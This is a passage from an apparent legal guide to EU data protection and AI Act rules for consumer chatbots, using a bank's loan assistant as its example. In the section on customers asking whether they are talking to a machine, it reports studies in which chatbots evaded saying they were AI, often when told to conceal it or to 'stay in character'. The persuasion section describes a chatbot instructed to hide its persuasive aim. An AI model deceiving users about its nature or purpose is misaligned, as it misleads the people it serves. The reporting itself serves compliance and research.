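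People often reveal sensitive facts without stating them, and the CJEU has interpreted Article 9 to cover this. In *OT* (2022), the Court considered a Lithuanian law that required officials to declare private interests, some of which an ethics commission then published online. A declaration that named an official's partner could indirectly reveal the official's sexual orientation, so the Court treated it as special category data. In the Meta ruling a year later, the Court applied Article 9 to visits to websites on sensitive subjects, regardless of whether the resulting information was correct or the company wanted it. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), the Court held that the details of customers' Amazon orders for pharmacy-only medicines were health data, even though the medicines needed no prescription and the buyer might have ordered them for someone else.

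These rulings matter for any tool with a text box. A customer who tells the loan assistant that they missed three payments during chemotherapy has disclosed health data, even though the bank never asked for it. A question about loans for fertility treatment allows a similar inference about health. The exception for data that people have "manifestly made public" does not apply, because a private chat isn't public.

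The Meta ruling makes the problem worse for anyone who stores or trains on chats in bulk. If a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, the prohibition covers the whole set, even if only one item is sensitive, unless an exception applies. Read literally, this could cover almost any large collection of conversations, because someone will eventually mention an illness or a trade union. The bank's safest course is to ask customers to leave such details out, to filter chats before storing them and to get explicit consent where it needs the information. It should also keep such details out of its credit model. From 20 November 2026, rules under the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive bar lenders from using special category data to assess creditworthiness for consumer loans.

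### What the privacy notice must contain

The purpose of a privacy notice is to inform, though companies often present it as something to accept. They must provide it whichever legal basis they use. Article 12 requires the notice to be concise, easily accessible and written in clear and plain language, particularly when the reader is a child.

When people provide data themselves, for instance by typing into a chat, Article 13 requires the controller to tell them at that point:

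- who the controller is and how to contact it, and how to reach its data protection officer if it has one;
- each purpose and its legal basis, and the interest pursued if the basis is legitimate interests;
- who will receive the data, and whether any of it will leave the European Economic Area and under what safeguards;
- how long the controller will keep the data, or how it will decide this;
- that they can ask to see, correct, delete, restrict or transfer their data, object to its use, withdraw consent and complain to an authority;
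- whether they have to provide the data, and what happens if they don't;
- whether the controller makes automated decisions and, if so, meaningful information about the logic and the likely consequences.

Article 14 applies when the data come from someone other than the customer, as when the bank obtains a credit report. The bank must then also name the source and the kinds of data. It must inform the customer within a month, or sooner if it contacts the customer or passes the data on before then. The controller does not have to inform people individually if this would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. Developers who train models on public web pages rely heavily on this exception because they rarely know how to contact the people the data are about.

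This is too much information for a chat window, so regulators recommend layered notices. Under the transparency guidelines that the EDPB adopted from its predecessor in 2018, the first layer should cover the purposes, the controller's identity, people's rights and whatever will affect people most or surprise them. The loan assistant's first layer might read: "Example Bank uses your messages to answer you and keeps them for six months. If you agree, we also use them to improve this assistant. You can object, see your data or delete it here." Links would lead to the details of each use and to the full notice.

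A layered privacy notice can fail to inform people if the company puts reassuring facts in the first layer and surprising ones in the third. Article 21(4) of the GDPR partly guards against this. A company that relies on legitimate interests must explicitly bring the right to object to people's attention, separately from other information and no later than its first communication with them.

### The EDPB's opinion on AI models

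It is unclear whether the GDPR applies to a model itself once a company has trained it on personal data. The Irish Data Protection Commission (2024), which supervises many large technology companies, put this question to the EDPB in September 2024. It also asked how companies can use legitimate interests to justify training and using models. Matheson's *EDPB Publishes Eagerly Anticipated Opinion on AI Models* lists a further question, about what happens if a developer trained a model unlawfully. The EDPB answered in Opinion 28/2024, adopted on 17 December 2024.

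On the first question, the EDPB refused to treat models as anonymous by default. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it, or of obtaining such data through queries, is insignificant, so the answer can differ from one model to another. Mondaq's *EDPB Opinion on AI Models and Data Protection Compliance* calls this test a high threshold and notes that developers need extensive records to show they have met it. Hamburg's data protection authority had argued a few months earlier that a large language model stores no personal data, because it breaks text into fragments and keeps only statistical relations between them. The EDPB's approach fits the evidence better, since researchers have repeatedly made models reproduce names and contact details from their training data.

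The EDPB accepted that a company might rely on legitimate interests to develop a chatbot that assists users. Much depends on what people could reasonably expect, which in turn depends on whether they had made the data public, where the developer found the data, what relationship they have with the developer and whether they know the data are online. Safeguards beyond what the law requires, such as an unconditional right to opt out before training, can make this basis available where it otherwise would not be.

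The EDPB distinguished three situations in which a developer has trained a model unlawfully. If the developer keeps using a model that contains personal data, the authorities have to judge case by case how far the original breach affects the later use. If another company deploys such a model, it should first carry out an appropriate assessment of whether the developer broke the law. If the developer has made the model anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to it, and the earlier breach does not make later uses unlawful.

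The second situation is the important one for the bank. If it rents a model for its loan assistant, it should ask the supplier where the training data came from and whether a court or authority has found a breach. A bank will rarely be able to check the answers in detail, and the depth of assessment the EDPB expects depends on the risk.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a consultation version from July, cover the automated copying of web pages. They suggest that private developers set precise collection criteria, consider synthetic data first and leave out websites that clearly oppose scraping. They also recommend filters to exclude certain categories of data.

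### The Italian decisions on Replika and ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has applied these rules to two chatbots. Neither is built for a particular decision, but people ask both for advice on personal matters. The failings the Garante found could occur in any consumer tool.

Replika is a companion chatbot from the US company Luka. The Garante blocked it in Italy in February 2023 and fined Luka €5 million in April 2025. It found that Luka had not identified a legal basis for the various ways Replika used personal data, and that the privacy notice was inadequate in several respects. Luka claimed to exclude minors but had no way of checking users' ages when the Garante intervened. It later added age checks, but the Garante still considered them deficient. The Garante also opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trained the model.

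The Garante temporarily blocked ChatGPT in March 2023 and lifted the block a month later, after OpenAI made changes. In its final decision, announced in December 2024, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. It found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis and had not properly informed the people concerned. OpenAI also lacked age checks and had failed to notify the Garante of a March 2023 data breach. The Garante ordered the company to run a six-month campaign in the Italian media to explain how ChatGPT uses data and how people can object.

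OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and appealed. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. The decision to fine OpenAI still shows how one authority read the law, but companies and regulators can no longer treat it as settled.

In both cases, the Garante's main complaint about legal basis was that the company had not chosen one in time. It did not rule out legitimate interests as a basis for training. It passed the ChatGPT file to the Irish regulator because OpenAI had by then set up its European headquarters in Dublin. A company can avoid much of what the Garante criticised by preparing a written legal basis for each use, a notice that matches it and a working age check before launch.

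### The proposed rules on data for AI development

The Commission's GDPR Omnibus proposal would change two of the rules that cause AI developers the most difficulty. A new Article 88c would let companies rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI, and a new exception to Article 9 would cover sensitive data that end up in AI systems. Neither change is law yet.

The member states opposed Article 88c in a compromise text of 15 April 2026, and Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported the matter as settled. Industry groups pressed for the provision's return. Their *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026), published in September by the Hungarian technology association IVSZ, argued that a mention in a recital gave companies too little certainty. It warned that national authorities might interpret the recital differently and that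 small firms would face long and costly assessments. The Irish presidency of the Council restored the provision as Article 88bis, and the member states approved it in October.

The likely effect of Article 88bis is disputed. According to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned, because relying on legitimate interests requires this balancing test. On this reading, Article 88bis would mostly confirm what many developers already do and what the EDPB accepts in some cases.

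noyb reads it very differently. In noyb's *AI* (2026), the group argues that the text presumes that a company's interest prevails whenever it uses data "in the context of AI", including data that people entered decades ago and data about people who were never its customers. Its founder, Max Schrems, calls this "digital expropriation". noyb also expects large US companies to benefit most, because they hold the most data.

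A court would probably still require some balancing, but noyb has identified a real risk. Companies would argue that legislators had already struck the balance in their favour, and a regulator that disagreed would find it harder to make its case than it does today.

The two sides also disagree about the safeguards. noyb dismisses the article's reference to the right to object because the right would apply anyway. That is correct for processing based on legitimate interests. However, Cornelißen reports that the Council wants the right to cover all processing for AI, whatever the legal basis. This would be a modest gain, because the right currently covers only processing based on legitimate interests or public tasks, and direct marketing. It may be of limited use after training, because it is difficult to remove one person's data from a model.

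Germany voted against the Council's position, but for other reasons. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* reports that the German government had wanted the likely effects assessed first. On AI, the government had asked for more freedom for companies, including tighter limits on people's rights to information and correction, according to noyb's *KI* (2026).

The exception for sensitive data is narrower. The presidency wanted to limit it to "incidental and residual" processing, according to a note published by the Council of the EU. It wanted to give legal certainty to controllers who end up with sensitive data without setting out to use it. Cornelißen explains that a company that finds such data would have to delete it or, if that is technically impossible, keep it out of the system's answers and away from third parties.

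EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, objected to an earlier version with a similar sequence of duties. Its *Assessment of the first draft* acknowledged that the Council had tightened the Commission's text, but argued that sensitive data could still remain inside AI systems. That is true, and the exception is meant to allow it, because otherwise the Meta ruling could make a large training set unlawful over a few stray sentences about someone's health. It is harder to say who would check whether a developer had looked for sensitive data properly, or whether removing them was really impossible.

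The exception would help the bank, whose customers mention illnesses unprompted, but the company behind a symptom checker collects health data on purpose and would still need explicit consent or another exception.

EDRi also opposed a proposed exemption from the privacy notice for simple, low-risk relationships in which people already have the information. In the draft it assessed, the exemption would not apply if the controller meant to use the data for other purposes. If the exemption stays, EDRi wants controllers to prove that people have the information, and to provide a notice whenever they profile people or make automated decisions. Under those conditions, a local club might no longer need to send its members a notice, but the bank would still need one for its loan assistant.

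## Telling people that they are dealing with AI

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the AI Act has required providers to design chatbots and similar systems so that people learn they are dealing with AI. People who know this can decide how far to trust an answer and may be less likely to rely on it too much.

The Article 50 Guidelines, which explain the duty in detail, appeared on 20 July 2026 in the European Commission's *Annex to the Communication to the Commission* (2026). In a covering note, *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), the Commission postponed formal adoption until all the translations were ready. The translations are now on the Commission's web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November. The Commission reportedly adopted the guidelines formally that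 day, and their Official Journal reference is C/2026/6005. Anyone who quotes the July text should check it against that version. The delay did not affect the duty, which comes from the Act.

### Who has to give the notice

The duty falls on the provider, even if it is based outside the EU or releases the system under an open-source licence. Systems built and run solely for scientific research are exempt. If a software company, under its own brand, supplies the loan assistant to the bank, the company has to build in the notice. The European Commission expects the notice to reach everyone who interacts with the system, whoever deploys it.

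As a deployer, the bank has no duty of its own under Article 50(1). This is a weakness, because the deployer often controls the web page on which the chat appears. *Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies further down the supply chain can leave out a label or banner. A bank that did so would still run a legal risk, because consumer law prohibits misleading omissions about the main characteristics of a service, and hiding that a machine provides it could well be one.

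### What counts as direct interaction

The duty covers AI systems that are intended to interact directly with people. The European Commission takes interaction to mean a two-way exchange, in which a person provides text, speech or some other input and the system responds to it. Either side may start. The exchange is direct if the system itself replies, usually at once or nearly so. For a bank's various tools, the test works out like this:

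| Tool | Notice under Article 50(1)? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chat window that answers questions about loans | Yes | The system replies to the customer itself |
| AI voice agent on the telephone | Yes | Speech counts as much as text |
| Email that an AI agent writes and sends | Yes | No person stands between the system and the customer |
| Email that an employee drafts with AI, checks and sends | No | The customer is dealing with the employee |
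| Fixed out-of-office reply | No | It is not an AI system |
| List of recommended loans on a web page | No | The customer cannot converse with it |
| Credit-scoring model in the back office | No | The customer only sees the result |

The bank must still tell customers that they are dealing with AI if an employee only glances at the chats. It is exempt only if employees review the replies properly and send them as the customer's main contact. If some replies come from staff and others straight from the AI, the customer must be able to tell which ones the AI wrote.

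Article 50(1) deals with people mistaking an AI system for a person. It does not cover the scoring model, because an applicant who receives a score does not make that mistake. Other rules have to cover the model's influence on the decision.

A benefits checker that works as a chat clearly needs a notice. It is less clear whether a checker that takes a single set of answers and returns a single result needs one. The Commission accepts that one prompt and one reply can amount to an interaction, but it excludes single-turn route planners and decision-support systems whose output the user merely sees. An authority can add a sentence at the top of the form with almost no effort, so it is hardly worth arguing about whether the notice is required.

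AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making bookings or negotiating contracts, raise a further problem because they may contact people who never chose to use them. If a customer sends an agent to negotiate a loan with a bank employee, the Commission wants the agent to disclose that it is AI and whom it is acting for. Article 50(1) mentions only the fact of dealing with AI, so a provider could dispute the second requirement. A provider that can't predict whether its agent will meet people must design it to identify itself whenever it is reasonably likely to be dealing with a person.

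### What the notice must say, when and how

The Act prescribes no wording, but the notice has to state explicitly that the person is dealing with an AI system and not a human. Under Article 50(5), the notice must be clear and distinguishable, come no later than the first interaction and meet any accessibility rules that apply to the service. The European Commission explains that people must be able to notice the information, understand it and distinguish it from its surroundings. The first interaction is determined separately for each person, and the notice should appear at least once at the start of a session.

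The Commission lists several methods that are not enough by themselves:

- a statement that appears only in the terms and conditions, a web address or the documentation;
- a hidden watermark or other mark that only software can read;
- a vague word such as "assistant", or a human-like image that may mislead people;
- a general statement that services on the website use AI;
- a technical description such as "this system uses LLMs" (large language models), which many people would not understand.

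Suitable ways to tell people that they are dealing with AI include a banner, a first message in the chat or a spoken sentence at the start of a call. A distinctive tone can help blind users recognise the system but is not enough on its own. The Commission recommends placing the notice near the box where people type. If a tool is open to the general public, the provider must also consider children, older people and people with disabilities, even if it does not aim the tool at them.

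*Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes how a company checked its chatbot against Article 50(1). The company relied on a common AI icon, a feature name similar to that of a well-known chatbot, and an introductory message that explained how to use the system, warned that AI can make mistakes and advised users to verify the results. It concluded that it did not need to change the product. Under the guidelines, the name alone would be weak evidence of compliance, and the message would be safer if its first sentence told users outright that they were talking to AI.

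One prominent notice before the first exchange will usually be enough. The Commission considers reminders likely to be necessary in riskier settings. Its examples are financial advice, insurance, legal assistance, health advice, complaints, AI companions and systems that deal with vulnerable people. The loan assistant, the symptom checker and the legal chatbot therefore probably all need reminders.

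The Commission does not say how often people should be reminded that they are dealing with AI. It warns that too many notices lead to "banner blindness", where people stop noticing them. A bank could reasonably remind customers when the stakes rise, for example when the assistant moves from answering questions to recommending a loan, and again before the customer applies.

### Two opening messages for the loan assistant

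Suppose the chat window shows a photograph of a smiling woman beside this message:

> "Hi, I'm Sofia, your personal loan assistant! Tell me what you're planning and I'll find the right loan for you."

A company's chat window might show a name, a photograph and the word "Assistant", with a link below to terms that mention AI near the end. This does not comply with the duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI. The name and photograph suggest an employee, "Assistant" could also describe one, and few customers will read the terms before they start typing.

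A compliant message could be just as short:

> "You are chatting with an AI system, not a person. It can answer questions about our loans and suggest one, but it can make mistakes. To speak to an employee, select 'Talk to a person'."

Article 50(1) requires only the first sentence. The others help customers decide what to do with the information. The bank could keep the name Sofia if the message made clear that Sofia is an AI system, though it would do better to drop the photograph. An "AI" badge beside the text box could stay visible throughout the chat. The bank must still tell customers in its privacy notice what it does with their messages.

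### Why the exception for obvious AI rarely helps

A provider does not have to tell people that they are dealing with AI if this is obvious, in the circumstances, to a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". The test comes from consumer law, and the provider has to show that it is met. The European Commission wants the exception to apply only where almost no doubt remains.

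The Commission's examples of the exception for obvious AI interactions are mostly specialist tools, such as a coding assistant available only to professional developers or a diagnostic system for trained doctors. The provider of a tool that consumers can use must consider its less experienced users. If they include children, older people or people with little knowledge of AI for whom the interaction is less obvious, the Commission says the provider cannot rely on the exception. The provider also cannot rely on most people knowing that chatbots exist, because they may still fail to recognise one.

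*RealityTest* (2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, asked 503 people in a nationally representative UK sample whether they had ever been unsure if they were dealing with a human or an AI. Nearly 63% said they had. Most of the experiences they described involved customer service, so a bank's chat window is a typical place for this doubt.

A provider could argue that the Commission has made the test stricter than the Act does. Article 50(1) refers to a reasonably observant person, and the guidelines come close to requiring that the AI be obvious to everyone who might use the tool. A court might accept that argument for a famous chatbot on its own website, but few companies will want to litigate the point because a notice costs little. Even if the exception applies, consumer law may require a company that sells a chatbot subscription to disclose the AI before the customer signs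 up.

The only other exception is for systems that the law authorises to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crime. It does not cover systems that the public uses to report crimes, so a bank's AI hotline for reporting fraud needs a notice.

### When a customer asks whether it is a machine

The European Commission also expects a system to disclose that it is AI whenever someone asks what it is, or when the conversation suggests that they are confused about this. This disclosure depends on how the model behaves, unlike a banner, which a provider can check by looking at the screen.

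Models have varied widely in how often they disclose that they are AI. *RealityTest* placed 17 text models in roles such as a bank's customer service agent and asked them directly whether they were human or AI. Depending on the model, they disclosed that they were AI in 8% to 92% of cases. For six speech models, the range was 10% to 57%. The researchers counted evasive answers as failures, so a low score does not mean that a model usually claimed to be human. Some newer models disclosed much more often than older ones from the same company. OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, did so in 13% of cases and GPT-5.1 in 86%.

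The customer's wording also accounted for more of the variation in results than the choice of model did. When the researchers asked more than 750 people how they would find out whether they were talking to a machine, only 31% of the replies contained a direct question. Others asked, for instance, whether the other party was married or could join a video call. A provider that tests its chatbot only with "Are you a bot?" will miss many of the ways customers express doubt.

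A single instruction to conceal the AI's identity pushed disclosure below 30% even in the best models. The bank can often write such instructions itself, and telling the assistant to "stay in character as Sofia" might be enough to make it evasive. The bank should test the finished assistant with its own instructions in place rather than rely on the model developer's results.

### Telling applicants that AI helps to decide

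Article 26(11) of the AI Act partly fills the gap that Article 50(1) leaves for back-office systems. Deployers that use a high-risk system listed in Annex III to make or help make decisions about people must tell those people that they are subject to its use, even if they never interact with it. A bank must therefore inform a customer who applies on paper and talks only to an employee, if the employee relies on a credit score from a high-risk system.

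The article does not specify what else the notice should contain, but under Recital 93 it should include the system's purpose and the type of decision, and deployers should tell people about their right to an explanation. The Act does not set a precise time for the notice. The sensible time is before the application, because a notice that arrives with the refusal would come too late for an applicant who would have preferred another bank.

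The European Commission allows companies to combine the Article 26(11) notice with the one under Article 50. Before a customer applies, the loan assistant could say, "You are still dealing with an AI system. It will assess whether you can repay this loan and will accept or refuse your application. You can ask us to explain the decision." The first sentence is the Article 50 reminder, and the rest covers Article 26(11).

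Like the other high-risk duties for Annex III systems, this one starts on 2 December 2027 and may not cover scoring systems already in use by then. In the meantime, applicants depend on the GDPR, which requires the privacy notice to mention automated decisions. That requirement leaves out many cases in which a score only influences an employee.

Article 26(11) does not cover medical-device software that is high-risk only through Annex I, so a clinic that uses such software to help choose a treatment has no duty under this provision to tell the patient about it.

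### Emotion recognition and AI-generated content

Article 50 contains three further duties, which affect public decision-support tools less often.

Article 50(3) requires deployers to inform people when an emotion-recognition system is analysing them, or when a system is categorising them by their biometric data. If the bank's telephone line analyses callers' voices for signs of stress, the bank has to tell them. The Act defines emotion recognition by its use of biometric data, such as a voice or a face, so software that detects anger in typed messages does not count.

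Under Article 50(2), providers must mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect, with exceptions such as standard editing. A chatbot that also produces images can be subject to both Article 50(1) and Article 50(2). The mark helps platforms and researchers trace content, but a customer reading a chat will not see it, so it cannot replace the notice.

Article 50(4) requires deployers to label deepfakes and AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The rule for text would affect a newspaper that publishes AI-written summaries of party manifestos beside its voting-advice tool. The newspaper need not label the summaries if a competent person has reviewed their substance and someone takes editorial responsibility. The European Commission requires the review to include fact-checking, so correcting grammar is not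 enough.

A voluntary Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, published on 10 June 2026, sets out ways to meet the marking and labelling duties. According to Faegre Drinker (2026), the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, confirmed in July that the code was adequate. Companies that sign and follow the code can use it to demonstrate compliance. Others must show that their own methods are adequate, for example by comparing them with the code's. The code does not cover the notice that a chatbot gives its users, so signing it would not help the bank show that the loan assistant's opening message complies.

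### What disclosure does to trust and persuasion

The closest test of the idea behind Article 50(1) took place in the week before that provision began to apply. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. One group saw no notice. A second saw an "AI-generated" label before the chat and a banner throughout it. A third saw both of these and the chatbot's instructions, which were to persuade participants and hide that aim.

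Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a notice and by 13.1 points with the AI label. The researchers could rule out an effect of the label larger than 3.7 points in either direction. Of those who saw the label, 98% remembered it afterwards, so people had not overlooked it. With the instructions on display, support rose by only 6.3 points.

The likely reason is that participants already knew they were talking to AI. In every group, including the one without a label, 98% or 99% said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot. But participants in an online study may be more likely to expect a chatbot than customers who contact a bank, and many of those surveyed for *RealityTest* had been unsure in such situations. This could limit how far a provider can rely on the result to argue that its own chatbot is obviously AI. The experiment shows that a label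 has little effect on people who already know they are talking to AI, but it doesn't establish how much a label helps others.

Even they might not become more sceptical. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite an earlier experiment in which conversations with an AI were about equally persuasive whether people believed they were talking to an AI or a human. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports a similar result for written messages. In this study of about 1,600 Americans, AI-written messages moved views on public policies by an average of 9.74 percentage points. Nearly 95% of the participants who saw a label believed it, but it did not significantly affect how much their views changed, how accurate they judged the message to be or how willing they were to share it.

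In 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann (2025), people who disclosed that they had used AI were trusted less, apparently because others saw their work as less legitimate. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) reports that the experiments had more than 3,000 participants in total and that trust fell whether or not participants already suspected AI use. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) reviews similar findings for news, including a study in which readers had less trust in articles labelled as AI-generated, even though they rated them as accurate and fair.

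These results don't transfer easily to the loan assistant. A manager who admits to using AI may look as though they have avoided work they were supposed to do, but a chatbot that identifies itself has not passed off anyone else's work as its own. The audience matters too. *LLM or Human?* (2026) found that machine-learning experts rated research summaries higher for trust and quality when told that AI was involved, perhaps because researchers increasingly regard such disclosure as good professional practice.

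For financial advice, source labels seem to matter less than how the advice is written. Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *Trustworthy FinAInce*, asked 285 US adults to rate personal finance advice. The recommendation for each decision stayed the same, but it was written in the style of an AI assistant, a certified planner or an online community, and its source label was correct, wrong or missing. Style had the broadest effect on how people judged the advice and its safety. Labels mainly changed how knowledgeable the source seemed.

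This complicates Article 50, because a chatbot can say that it is AI and then answer in the confident tone of a financial planner. However, the participants judged imaginary cases and had no money at stake.

### Ignored notices and lost advice

Many people have learned to click through privacy banners without reading them, and they could come to treat notices about AI the same way. Gausen and colleagues cite evidence that warnings lose their effect as people get used to them. The high recall in the UK experiment only partly answers this concern, because each participant had just one short conversation with the chatbot. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr accept that even their fuller disclosure might work less well once people had seen it many times.

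Gausen and colleagues want models themselves to disclose that they are AI when asked. This would give people the information when they want it, even if a company removed the banner. It would do little for customers who never think to ask, so it works better as an addition to the opening notice than as a replacement, and the guidelines already require both.

Another objection is that notices may put people off good advice. If a symptom checker correctly tells someone to go to hospital, and the person stays at home because the advice came from a machine, the notice has done harm. The evidence that notices have this effect is weaker than the evidence that they reduce trust. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of earlier research, describes an experiment in which people considered a source less competent once they learned it was AI, but rated its advice just as highly and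 were just as willing to use it. Other studies in the survey found that AI labels made arguments less persuasive.

Leaving people unsure whether they are dealing with AI can also distract them. When the experts in *LLM or Human?* were unsure who had written a summary, they started looking for robotic phrases and paid less attention to its scientific merit. A bank customer who suspects a chatbot may be distracted in the same way. There is also a case that people who are deciding about their health or their debts are entitled to know what is advising them, even if some of them then make worse choices.

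Most of these experiments measured attitudes, ratings or intentions, so they do not show whether a notice helps people accept good advice and reject bad advice. This is what the Commission means by calibrating trust. A notice that reduced trust in all advice equally, or had no effect, would not achieve it.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr conclude that regulators should also require disclosure of what a system is meant to achieve. They suggest the EU's rules on political advertising as a model, because these already require advertisers to name their sponsors. For the loan assistant, the equivalent might be "I recommend only this bank's loans". Article 50 does not require such a statement, though it could be more useful to a borrower than being told that the adviser is a machine.

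Companies have little reason to volunteer such information. In the UK experiment, people who saw the chatbot's instructions thought worse of the campaign behind it and supported stronger penalties against it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want the disclosure to be compulsory and open to audit, since a company could otherwise misrepresent its aims. Their experiment does not separate the effect of learning that the chatbot was meant to persuade from the effect of learning that it was instructed to hide this. A bank that openly says it is selling its own loans might lose much less trust.

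## When a tool's output counts as an automated decision

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts automated decisions, meaning those that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The article applies only if all three conditions in the table hold.

| Condition | Met | Not met |
|---|---|---|
| There is a decision about a person | Refusing someone's loan application | Calculating the average income of all applicants |
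| It is based solely on automated processing | An online form rejects everyone below a set score | An employee reads the application and the score, then decides |
| It has legal or similarly significant effects | Refusing housing benefit; cancelling a contract; rejecting a job applicant | Recommending a film; choosing most online advertisements |

The machine does not have to use AI, so a lender that rejects people with a fixed formula also makes automated decisions.

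Legal effects are fairly easy to recognise because they change someone's rights. For "similarly significant" effects, the EDPB relies on its predecessor's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2018). The relevant factors are whether the decision strongly affects a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, how long the effect lasts, and whether it excludes people or discriminates against them. The sum involved can be small. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which the CJEU decided in 2025, began when a phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check.

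Article 22 of the GDPR can apply to decisions that benefit the person concerned. The EU's separate directive on data protection in policing refers to "adverse" legal effects, but Article 22 does not use that word. A bank that automatically approves simple loan applications and sends doubtful ones to staff is therefore still making automated decisions when it approves the simple ones.

### A prohibition with three exceptions

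Lawyers used to disagree about whether Article 22 applied only if people invoked it or banned automated decisions by default. The wording, which gives people a "right", supports the first reading. Regulators preferred the second, and the CJEU confirmed it in the SCHUFA case in 2023. A bank with no exception to rely on therefore breaks the law if it refuses an application automatically, even if the applicant doesn't object.

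**Contract.** A company may make an automated decision if this is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person. According to the EDPB's guidelines, an automated decision is not necessary if a less intrusive method would work as well. But an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to draw up a shortlist. A bank could argue much the same for small online loans that customers expect within minutes. The argument would be weaker for mortgages, which take weeks and involve staff anyway.

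EU or national law can authorise automated decisions if it also protects the people concerned. German social law, for example, lets authorities issue decisions fully automatically when nothing about the case calls for an official to handle it.

The person can explicitly consent to an automated decision. To make the consent freely given, a bank could let applicants choose between an instant answer from the assistant and an employee's answer within two days, on the same terms.

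A company that relies on contract or consent must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. People are also entitled to an explanation. If a law authorises the decision, that law must contain suitable safeguards. A decision remains automated even if the company offers a review afterwards, so the company still needs one of the exceptions.

Under Article 22(4), an automated decision may use special category data only with suitable safeguards and either the person's explicit consent or a basis in a law that serves a substantial public interest, so a contract is not enough. Under Recital 71, automated decisions should not concern children.

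### The SCHUFA case

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders a score that estimates how likely a person is to repay, based on how people with similar characteristics have behaved. A lender refused a loan to a woman, known in the proceedings as OQ, after receiving unfavourable information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held about her and told it to delete entries she considered wrong.

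In July 2018 SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined its method. It would not reveal which factors it used or how it weighted them, because it regarded these as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions. OQ complained to the data protection authority of Hesse, which rejected her complaint in June 2020, and she sued the authority in the Wiesbaden Administrative Court.

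The Wiesbaden judges saw a gap in the law. If only the lender had made a decision, only the lender would have to explain it to OQ, but the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The judges asked the CJEU whether calculating the score could itself be an automated decision.

In the SCHUFA case, the CJEU ruled on 7 December 2023 that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it calculates a probability score about a person and a third party "draws strongly" on that score to establish, carry out or end a contract with them. The Court interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include calculating the score. SCHUFA's scoring was automated because it was profiling. Its effect was significant because, according to the Wiesbaden court's findings, banks refused consumer loans in almost every case where the score was too low.

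So if a loan officer at the lender makes the final decision but nearly always follows the agency's score, the score can be an automated decision even if the officer's refusal is not.

The agency then needs its own exception. It seldom has a contract with the people it scores, but it could try to rely on the lender's contract, because Article 22 refers to a contract with "a data controller". It would still have to show that the score was necessary. The CJEU expressed serious doubts about whether Germany's special provision on scoring, section 31 of its Federal Data Protection Act, was compatible with EU law. A government bill to replace the provision lapsed with the early election of February 2025.

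### What the ruling means for other suppliers

The judgment concerns credit agencies, but its reasoning applies to any company that scores people for someone else, such as by rating prospective tenants for landlords or job applicants for employers. Who has to comply with Article 22 depends largely on whether the supplier is a controller. If the supplier only runs the bank's scoring model as a processor, the bank has to comply. A company that calculates scores from its own pool of data is a controller and may be making automated decisions itself.

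Such a supplier's legal position depends on what its customers do with the score, which is hard for it to control. The CJEU did not define "draws strongly", and a supplier cannot observe how every customer's loan officers use the score. It can ask customers how they use its scores and write limits into its contracts. After the judgment, SCHUFA said most of its customers considered its scores important but not usually decisive on their own. Such assurances are weak evidence if the customers' records show that people below a certain score almost never get a contract.

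### How national courts and authorities have applied it

Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the SCHUFA ruling outside credit scoring within two weeks. The country's public employment service had developed a system that estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work and sorted them into groups, which affected the support they could expect. The data protection authority had prohibited the system, but a lower court lifted the ban because counsellors had the final say. On 21 December 2023 the Supreme Administrative Court overturned that judgment. It held that the estimate could itself be an automated decision if it largely determined what the counsellors did, and it sent the case back for the lower court to examine whether it did. The SCHUFA ruling can therefore also apply to public authorities that produce scores for their own staff to use.

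In Germany, the original case returned to Wiesbaden, where the court ruled in OQ's favour in November 2025 and found that SCHUFA had not explained her score adequately. The Bayreuth Regional Court awarded another claimant €3,000 in compensation in April 2025, but other courts have dismissed claims from people who could not show that a company had turned them down mainly because of their score. This is hard to prove because the company holds the evidence.

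Regulators can get that evidence more easily. In September 2025, Hamburg's data protection authority announced a €492,000 fine against a financial company that had automatically refused credit-card applications from customers with good credit records and then failed to explain the refusals properly.

### When a human signature is too nominal

A company cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee sign off on the machine's output. Under the EDPB's guidelines, the employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. Routinely applying the machine's result without any real influence on it does not count as human involvement.

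The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar test to Uber in April 2023. Uber had deactivated the accounts of several drivers it suspected of fraud, and argued that a specialist team had reviewed the cases. The court found that Uber had not shown the review to be much more than symbolic, partly because nobody had spoken to the drivers first.

A court or regulator would probably ask similar things about a bank's loan officers:

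- Do they see the applicant's payslips and explanations, or only the score?
- How long do they spend on each case?
- May they depart from the score without a manager's permission, and do they ever do so?
- Do they understand what the score leaves out?

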